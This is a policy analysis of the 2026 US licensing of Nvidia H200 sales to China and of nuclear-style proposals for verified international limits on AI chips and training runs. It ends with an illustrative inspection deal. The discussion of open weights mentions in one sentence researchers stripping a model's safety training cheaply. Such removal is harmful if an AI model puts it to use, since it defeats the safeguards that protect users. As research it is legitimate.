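The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms. An application that meets them gets a case-by-case review, while others still face a presumption of denial. The main conditions are:

- **Performance:** the chip must score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. This admits the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer generations.
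- **Volume:** the processing performance of a chip model sold to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same model for use at home.
- **American supply:** the sale must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States must check samples from every shipment.
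- **Customer checks:** the buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens people who use the chips remotely. The exporter must list intended remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
- **Use:** the chips may not serve military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and military users may not have remote access to them.
- **Models:** a buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users missing from the licence, unless the bureau agrees. It also may not give military users access to such models.

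The volume limit for each chip model is half the number shipped to American customers since launch, so it rises as they buy more. If they had bought a million H200s, China could import 500,000. The limit keeps China's H200 imports below the American stock, but it does not account for the chips China already has from Huawei or from smugglers.

The laboratory test checks the seller more than the buyer. It confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the application states, which matters because Nvidia has often designed chips to fall just under a limit. It cannot show who later uses the chip or for what purpose.

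Negotiations also covered volume. In March officials were considering a combined cap of 75,000 H200s and equivalent AMD chips for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Approvals for Alibaba totaled exactly 75,000, but those for Tencent and its subsidiaries totaled twice that.

### Where the conditions stop

In nuclear terms, these are item-specific conditions, which apply to the exported chips but not to the rest of China's AI programme. A Chinese company may buy H200s for its shopping website and use Huawei chips for an army contract without breaking the conditions. The rule does not limit the size of training runs, require safety tests of the resulting models or give anyone the right to visit data centres that run on Chinese-made chips.

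The condition on model weights also covers what the buyer makes with the chips, much as American nuclear agreements cover plutonium that a buyer produces in American reactors. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would require Alibaba to get American permission before publishing a model trained on H200s.

Checking this would be very difficult. A laboratory can sometimes trace plutonium to the reactor that made it, but a model's weights carry no reliable trace of the chips that trained it. A company with both Nvidia and Huawei chips could say it had used the Huawei ones, and an outsider would need the data centre's records to disprove it.

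The ban on military use depends heavily on definitions. Alibaba, Tencent, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, yet all four received approvals. These approvals did not necessarily break the ban, because export regulations define a "military end user" separately, and being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips. But a company can have both civilian and military customers, and the United States mostly has to rely on the company's own account of which of them use the chips.

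The bureau says it will routinely confirm what applicants certify, by any method it thinks appropriate. Inside China, its officers need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer. Nvidia doesn't seem to have done the checking itself. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that the lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators under oath on 2 December that he knew of no Nvidia checks in China on where the delivered H200s had ended up. This does not prove that the chips were diverted, but American nuclear officials were at least supposed to make yearly visits to the US-supplied reactors in China.

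Teter also said that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out the conditions for Chinese buyers, and that he sent a draft to prospective customers and worked their edits into a proposal for Washington. Those who will be inspected normally help negotiate the terms of inspection, as India did. It is less usual for the seller's lawyer to carry drafts between the two sides, because Nvidia would profit from any terms that allowed the sale.

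Nvidia resisted some of the conditions. *Exclusive-Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in February the company had not accepted the customer checks drafted for a sale to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Later that month, Nvidia announced its first licence, for a small number of H200s.

### How many chips China bought

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell China more than 3.4 million chips and the bureau approved over 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The four companies on the Pentagon's list accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. The Information reported that Kessler pushed his staff to approve the sales, sometimes over the objections of other agencies, according to Stanciuc's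 summary in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

Hardly any of these chips had reached China at the time. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) notes that the bureau's records, dated 11 May, mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few.

Beijing hesitated to let its companies buy American AI chips. Officials had already discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, partly to protect demand for Chinese chips. In August 2026 the government began to admit H200s under import licences granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. The American rule made that difficult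 because it had eased sales only to users in Macau and China, which under American export rules includes Hong Kong. Licence applications for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere still faced a presumption of denial.

Several large internet companies eventually obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia would have sold 80,000 to 96,000 of them, around a tenth of the number approved by May. The US duty on them would be about $600 million if customs officers valued them at the sale price.

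On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. The halt came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the previous week over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Political pressure in Washington is therefore a likely explanation, though weak Chinese demand may have contributed.

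The H200 policy showed most clearly that Beijing valued permission to buy the chips less than Washington had assumed. Chinese companies wanted them, and in December 2025 Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. But the Chinese government was willing to go without most of the chips so that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers would have customers. The government would have to accept the limits in any agreement that offers chips in return, so the agreement has to appeal to the government, and the companies' enthusiasm is a poor guide to what it would concede.

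### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them by renting computing power in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and sending its work there over the internet. Export controls long focused on where the chips were, which left this route largely open.

On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires companies to obtain a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Existing data centres have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving such customers.

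Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across data centres that work together as one. This is a low threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

The same bureau had approved the sale of about a hundred times as many chips to Alibaba inside China. The two policies are hard to reconcile on security grounds, since the United States could more easily cut off a rented chip in Malaysia than one that Alibaba owns. They probably differ more because of who wrote them. According to the bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

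The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies are exempt if they report their shipments. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that people see online. Because this exemption is based on use, it raises the same difficulty as peaceful nuclear explosions did, since a customer could use the same chips to train a language model instead.

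Even so, a chip agreement could use one feature of the rule. The operator of a data centre outside China can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and can cut the customer off at any time, which the seller of a chip cannot do after delivery.

How much pressure this puts on China depends mostly on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, models two policies. If the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, American computing power peaks at seven times China's in 2027 and falls to between three and five times in 2030. If the United States enforces strict controls and stops the H200 sales, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027. By 2030 it could be 17 if China's chip production grows slowly, but only five if production grows fast. Under strict controls, American leverage would be greatest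 in the next year or two, and nobody can yet tell how much would remain by 2030.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

None of the January conditions requires a chip to provide any information about itself. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department six months to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before companies export them. Sellers would also have to report any sign of diversion.

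Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Representative Michael McCaul expects both parties to support legislation on chip exports in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Nvidia has developed software that can locate its newer chips, but customers can choose whether to install it.

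Location checks would be most useful against smuggling. They would reveal much less about chips sold legally to China, because they could not distinguish an Alibaba building from an army laboratory in the same city.

China has already objected to location tracking in AI chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, citing American politicians' calls for such tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator may have been looking for a reason to discourage purchases, but a government could reasonably worry about a foreign chip that reports its location, particularly if the next version could also report how it is being used or switch itself off.

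### What Trump and Xi have settled

The conditions on the H200 licences appear in an American regulation that the United States can change by itself, although Reuters describes the licences as an arrangement negotiated between Washington and Beijing. China has signed no public commitment about how it will use the chips. The obligations fall on the exporter and, through its contracts, on the Chinese buyers.

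Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in May and September 2026, and travelled to Shenzhen in November to meet him again. In September the two governments agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the 2024 agreement provided for verification.

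The two governments could eventually use a channel to negotiate limits, and it would help in a crisis. So far it has evidently not changed the terms of trade. In November, after the meetings in May and September, the Commerce Department still cited the January rule as the basis for its H200 licences.

The meeting in Shenzhen doesn't seem to have settled the future of chip sales either. On 21 November, Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that Nvidia's exports needed no further restrictions. Eight days later Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said that the United States would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. On 2 December, Rhodium Group still considered the choice between a deal and stricter enforcement open,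 and thought a muddle between the two was most likely. Such a muddle would make limits harder to negotiate, because China would have little reason to make concessions for chips that Washington might soon withhold, or might sell anyway.

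## 2023–2026: Proposals for a nuclear-style agreement on AI chips

The United States has so far sold or withheld AI chips without asking China for verifiable limits on its whole AI programme. Researchers have designed agreements that would set such limits, often using the nuclear system as a starting point.

The idea became popular in spring 2023, when three founders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. But according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single global institution had faded within a year because AI raised too many kinds of problem for one body to handle. Such an agency would also need something to offer the countries it inspected. The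 IAEA could offer help with nuclear technology, and most of the later designs for AI offer access to chips.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapted Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" to AI. The suppliers would be the United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating the most capable AI systems at home, sharing the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keeping chips and dangerous models from countries outside the agreement.

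The regulation would be fairly narrow. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would cover only models that have them. The benefits might include cheap access to AI models, computing power to run them, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a member could collect these benefits and then leave. That is a reason to offer access to models hosted in another member's data centres rather than chips, because the host can cut off that access.

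A central organisation would write the safety standards, and each government would enforce them at home. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance, with help from national intelligence agencies. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its chip supply.

O'Keefe leaves open whether China should join. Expulsion is a serious penalty because the allies control the supply chain, and O'Keefe accepts that if China builds its own chip industry, the agreement would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

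### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the chip controls in more detail. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set and monitor safeguards. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

Belfield compares this with Article III of the Nonproliferation Treaty, but the chip version would cover more than the chips sold. Importers would have to regulate all their most advanced AI development, including any that used other chips.

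Members would build the system in four steps:

1. Companies report every transfer of an advanced chip to a registry, and each chip may carry a unique number. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. The last recorded owner becomes responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add governance features to the chips.
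4. Members stop selling to countries outside the agency.

Random checks can work well because a large training run needs so many chips. For example, if 1% of the chips in a registry were missing, an auditor who checked 300 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Besides reporting a chip's location, the governance features could limit how it is used. Manufacturers could slow the connections between chips to stop buyers from combining thousands of them for a large training run. They could also make chips that slow down or stop unless the supplier regularly renews a digital permit. The permit would make chips more like reactor fuel, because the seller would keep its leverage after delivery. It would also confirm the fear behind China's complaint about "back doors" in Nvidia's chips.

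Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of the rivalry between the US and China, China's objections to export controls and American worries about espionage. But Belfield points out that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which American policy in 2024 did not.

### A club that includes China

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a third design, called NPT+. A few leading powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it and stop it from spreading. They would compensate other countries, for instance by letting them use AI models over the internet without having the models.

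The design would not restrict the computing infrastructure that the United States or China could build, so China would evidently be in the club. China would help control the supply of chips rather than accept limits to buy them. Inspectors would mostly track chips that crossed borders, and the club's members might only have to tell each other about things like their military doctrines.

Emery-Xu and colleagues favour light inspection of the great powers partly because they find no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is not a clear exception, because British analysts thought such weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of hydrogen bombs. The treaty also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. The United States accepted limits on missile defences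 the same year, when the defences hardly worked, and withdrew once they looked more promising.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under treaties signed in 1987 and 1991. But those treaties limited weapons that both countries had in abundance, and neither country had to stop developing new ones.

NPT+ would also do little about dangers that the great powers create themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it would be enough only if the temptation to take risks declined as AI improved. If each advance made further risks more tempting, even a small group of states would still have reason to take them.

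### Chips in return for monitoring

The fourth design does limit the great powers. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute, an American organisation, considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and each would have a veto.

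The treaty would measure training runs by their total number of calculations. Runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no approval.

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and register them. The rule would apply to any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 has the same processing performance as the H200s that the United States later approved for China. At a realistic but optimistic 989 trillion calculations a second per chip, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week:

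10²² ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

A small unregistered group of chips would need two years to reach the upper threshold, so its owner could break the reporting rule fairly easily but would find a banned run impractical.

Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it produced the same result. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

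Members could normally buy chips from one another but could not sell them to anyone else. Every council member would have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country could use it to build factories, leave the treaty and keep producing chips for years. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing, much as it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

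This design is the closest of the four to a chip bargain with China, which would gain secure access to foreign chips in return for accepting monitoring. It also deals with fungibility, because inspectors would monitor Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Monitoring would also cover military and intelligence data centres, though foreign inspectors might have less physical access to them.

Both countries would have to make very large sacrifices. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ calculations. The United States would also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to agree. They expect fear of extinction to change that, with chips as an additional incentive. Even if China signed such a treaty, this would not show that it would accept the same monitoring in exchange for chips alone.

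In 2026, the debate about actual chip sales to China involved more modest proposals. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argued that export rules should protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. The United States could pursue this goal without China's consent, although it would have to estimate how many chips China makes.

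### Whether chips still resemble uranium

Belfield's case for the nuclear comparison depends on the assumption that the best AI models will keep needing far more computing power. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run might take tens of millions of H100s and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Governments could then control AI through chips, which are scarce, come from few suppliers, sit in visible buildings and soon need replacing, although each of these advantages looks weaker than it did in 2024.

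Advanced AI chips are certainly scarce. Belfield and several co-authors estimated that they make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would barely affect phones or cars. But good models can require fewer of them than Belfield's forecast suggests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said rivalled the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite strict export controls, as Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, recounts. Scher and colleagues put R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ that Belfield described as the emerging standard for closer government scrutiny. At the speed used above, 1,000 H100s could do it in under seven weeks:

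4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 million seconds ≈ 47 days

This leaves out the experiments before a successful run, which also need chips. Still, a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed one of the most important Chinese models of its time.

The supply chain is also still concentrated. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, by Belfield's figures, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. In 2024 Belfield thought China was "years if not decades away" from making its own chips. China now makes some, and Beijing protects the market for them. Having few suppliers makes control easier only if all of them take part, as France's reprocessing sales in the 1970s showed.

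Larger data centres are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, the number in the R1 calculation, and expect that one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Buyers' need to replace outdated chips was supposed to give sellers lasting leverage, since Belfield expected chips to become outdated within years or even months. That estimate was too optimistic, as Chinese companies still wanted H200s after Nvidia had released better chips. Even when chips do become outdated, the seller gains leverage only if the buyer cannot get good replacements at home.

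The largest change since 2024 was political. Belfield believed that export controls had enough support from both American parties to last for the foreseeable future. In December 2025, Trump allowed H200 chip sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Washington research group FDD, calls this a "pay-to-play scheme". Every proposed agreement that penalises a country by refusing it chips needs a supplier willing to lose the sale.

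### Objections and replies

A common objection is that a chip agreement would divide the world into countries that may have advanced AI and countries that may not, as the Nonproliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no way to avoid this under NPT+, but they reply that the excluded countries could still share the economic benefits. O'Keefe adds that those countries should take the lead in deciding which benefits they want.

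Gomes cites estimates that the United States already has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Guaranteed access to models could be an improvement for a country with almost no advanced chips, but China has less reason to accept a lower rank. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance.

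Critics also argue that restricting chips encourages countries to smuggle them or make their own. Belfield replied that export controls already had this effect, and that an agreement would at least give buyers a legal alternative. This was a good answer in 2024, when China had no such alternative, but it is less convincing now that the United States has approved large sales to China without an agreement.

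Smuggling is a real but smaller problem. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,300 to 6,400 chips, less than 1% of the number Washington approved for China a year later. They would still be enough for several training runs on the scale of R1.

The hardest technical objection concerns the threshold. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, points out that the IAEA's significant quantities are fixed, whereas the equivalent amount of computing power changes whenever algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. The two thresholds in their treaty differ by a factor of 100, and at that rate the gap would close in a little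 over four years:

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Sixteen H100s could then do in a week what would take them two years today.

To address this, Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. They would also have governments ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. One precedent they cite, the American nuclear secrecy law of 1946, is discouraging because it did not delay other countries for long.

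Software raises a different problem because anyone can copy it. A country that hands over a kilogram of plutonium no longer has it, but a company can publish a model's weights and keep using them. Gomes notes that people can run smaller versions of such models on ordinary computers. In one experiment, researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

The usual reply is that inspectors should control training, which takes many chips, rather than try to recover copies. This could prevent new dangerous models but would not affect published ones. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using models already in circulation, and would ban only large-scale further training of them. Gomes prefers chips that record or restrict what they run, overseen by a body similar to the IAEA, so that developers could still publish their models.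 Such chips would help in data centres, but not with the computers people already own. Under either proposal, inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run before it finished, because no later penalty could retrieve the weights. The IAEA has weeks or months to notice missing spent fuel, and the 47 days in the example above are not much longer.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

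*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the works acknowledge that the two technologies differ. They often mention that software is intangible, that private companies lead AI development and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some of the works study particular nuclear cases closely, while others, including O'Keefe's, use the history more loosely to frame a proposal.

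Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite the differences, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, draws their attention to past failures and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These are good reasons to use the comparison as a way to think, but a chip agreement that copies nuclear rules will work only if chips resemble nuclear material in the ways that made those rules effective.

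The works in Hatz's review are mostly about the invention of the bomb, the Baruch Plan, the IAEA, the Nonproliferation Treaty and arms control between the superpowers. Sales of civilian nuclear technology to a country that keeps its nuclear weapons are a closer match for chip exports to China, but they are much less prominent in the review.

Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Governance features in chips would create the same difficulty. China would want to know exactly how the features worked before allowing them into its data centres, and the United States would worry that this knowledge would help China disable the features.

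## How the India terms would work in a chip agreement with China

Under a chip agreement modelled on the US nuclear agreement with India, China would buy American AI chips, open some data centres to inspectors and keep its military ones closed. The following version is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

- The United States allows China to buy 900,000 Nvidia H200 chips a year, delivered every quarter.
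- China lists the data centres that receive the chips. Foreign inspectors may visit them and install monitoring equipment.
- Listed data centres do no military work, and their operators declare every training run above an agreed size in advance.
- China may keep other data centres off the list, including all its military ones.
- If China breaks these rules, the deliveries stop.

The quota is close to the number of American chips that Washington approved for China in the six months to May 2026. It would use little of the American supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100 chips in 2026. The quota would be about 4% of that, because an H200 has the same processing performance as an H100.

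### Three possible scopes

Under the narrowest scope, inspectors would monitor only the imported chips, similar to item-specific safeguards. Under a wider scope, they would monitor everything in the listed data centres, including Chinese-made chips. The widest scope would cover all large data centres in China, including military ones, and would resemble comprehensive safeguards.

Comparing these scopes requires a common unit for American and Chinese chips, usually the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's processing performance divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

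Other Chinese companies make AI chips too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese manufacturers had supplied before any H200s arrived, and finds about 904,000 H100-equivalents, of which Huawei made 701,000. If Huawei's share has stayed the same, China's total output in 2026 will be:

880,000 ÷ (701,000 ÷ 904,000) ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents

This may be too low. The market research firm IDC put Huawei's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips at 28% in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia's at 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That leaves 38% for other companies, so Huawei's Chinese competitors may have grown.

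### How many Chinese chips the imports could release

Imported uranium could free Indian uranium for weapons, and imported chips could free Chinese chips in the same way. The number released is:

chips released = imports − growth in civilian use

There is no reliable public figure for how many chips China's armed forces use. Suppose they take 100,000 of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents China makes each year, and civilian companies take the other million. If civilian companies need only a million chips, they can replace 900,000 Chinese chips with imported ones. The supply available for uninspected military use could then grow from 100,000 to a million.

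For the second scope, suppose China listed data centres that received 65% of its new chips, the share of reactor capacity that India agreed to put under safeguards. China would add 2 million H100-equivalents a year, so the listed data centres would receive 1.3 million, made up of all the imports and 400,000 Chinese chips. The other 700,000 Chinese chips would stay outside inspection. The armed forces already used 100,000 of these, so the imports could free at most 600,000 more for military use.

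The table shows how many H100-equivalents a year the imports could release for uninspected use.

| Growth in civilian use | Imported chips only | Listed data centres | All large data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Half the imports | 450,000 | 450,000 | 0 |
| All the imports | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Including 400,000 Chinese chips in the inspections lowers the maximum release by a third if civilian demand is fixed, and makes no difference if civilian companies absorb half the imports. The release would fall to zero in every case only if China listed all its new chips except the 100,000 its armed forces already used. The number of chips left outside the inspections therefore matters more than the share inspected. If China filled its listed data centres with imported chips only, the second scope would be no better than the first.

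A fixed chip quota avoids one problem with the India deal, which let India import more uranium by listing more reactors for inspection. Under a quota, a longer list would only bring more Chinese chips under inspection, without letting China import more.

The zeros in the last column are correct only if China hides nothing. If it hid 5% of the chips it made, inspectors would miss 55,000 H100-equivalents a year. In theory, that is enough for 55 training runs the size of DeepSeek's R1 at once, each using 1,000 chips for 47 days.

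China also has a large existing stock of AI chips. ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. An agreement that covered only new chips would leave them uninspected, much as the agreement with India left out India's old spent fuel.

### When demand exceeds supply

The US government approved only about a quarter of the American chips that companies asked to sell to China. Chinese buyers may have inflated their orders because they expected cuts, but they clearly wanted more than they could get. A company that is short of chips will probably add H200s to its Huawei chips rather than give up the Huawei chips. That would put China near the bottom row of the table, where imports free up almost no domestic chips.

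But the Chinese government could still order Huawei to supply the armed forces first, and the imports would make this less disruptive for civilian companies. If the armed forces took an extra 500,000 H100-equivalents, civilian companies would lose half of their million without the agreement, but only about a quarter of their 1.9 million with it. India's imports similarly reduced the electricity it would have to give up for each bomb.

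So far, Beijing does not seem to have wanted American chips for this purpose. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. A government eager to free Huawei chips for its army would have let them in. Its priorities could change, though, especially in a crisis.

The chips also differ in what they do well, which the common unit does not show. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 are a version designed for processing users' prompts. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, considers the H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China. The imports would therefore add more to China's ability to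 train models than the table suggests, and the released chips would be more useful for running them.

This creates a problem that uranium did not. A Chinese company could train a model on inspected American chips, and the army could copy it and run it on uninspected Huawei chips. Even an agreement that freed no chips for military use could therefore help the Chinese military, unless it controlled where trained models went.

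### Who decides what is civilian

India had the "sole right" to decide which of its new reactors were civilian. China would probably want the same right, but it would be harder to apply to data centres. A cloud company such as Alibaba may serve a shop and an army contractor from the same building, and can move work between buildings in minutes.

The agreement could avoid the question by listing data centres by size instead of purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge whether any particular customer was military. China would have to list every large data centre, except for a fixed allowance that it could use however it liked. If the allowance for new chips were 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, imports could free up at most 100,000 more than the armed forces already used.

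But they would have to know how many chips China made. In Iran, the IAEA monitored the workshops that built centrifuges, and the equivalent here would be monitoring chip factories. Counting the high-bandwidth memory that most leading AI chips need might be easier, because few Chinese companies make it. But by Epoch AI's estimate, half of Huawei's 2026 chips use another kind of memory, and some of the rest use smuggled parts.

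China would probably resist factory inspections more than visits to data centres, and might demand the same access in the United States. President Johnson's 1967 offer to open American nuclear plants to inspectors excluded those of direct national security significance. If both countries had the same exception, with no limit on its size, China could keep inspectors out of any data centre by calling it military.

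The definition of "large" also has to suit both countries. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. A threshold based on the biggest American sites could exclude most Chinese ones.

A list of buildings inside China would leave out many of the chips that Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies can rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central figure is more than China had obtained from any single source at home, and Beijing's preference for keeping most of the licensed H200s outside the mainland could add to it. Civilian use of foreign data centres can free Chinese chips for other uses, just as imports can, so the agreement would have to count chips by who uses them as well as by where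 they are.

### A threshold that has to fall

As training methods improve, any threshold for inspection would have to fall. If it fell to a third of its level each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, inspectors who started with groups of 1,000 H100s would need to cover groups of 333 after one year, 111 after two, and 37 after three. The number of places to inspect would rise each year.

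*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise such thresholds using a broad set of tests of AI ability. When a new model matched an earlier model's score with less computing power, the panel would lower the threshold, keeping a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The paper's example of a flexible procedure is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its thresholds without a full vote in Parliament.

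That works less well between rivals, because each government would suspect the other's experts of choosing thresholds that suited their own companies. If both had to approve every change, either could also keep an outdated threshold in force. A safer rule would lower the threshold automatically each year unless both governments agreed to stop. Even then, they might eventually have to choose between inspecting thousands of small sites and accepting that the agreement no longer covered some dangerous training.

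### How quickly inspectors must notice misuse

A listed data centre could misuse its chips much faster than a state could turn spent fuel into a bomb. With 50,000 H200s, a training run the size of R1 would take less than a day:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (50,000 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 81,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

A run 25 times as large would take a little over three weeks. Either run could start and finish between monthly visits, so inspectors would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously.

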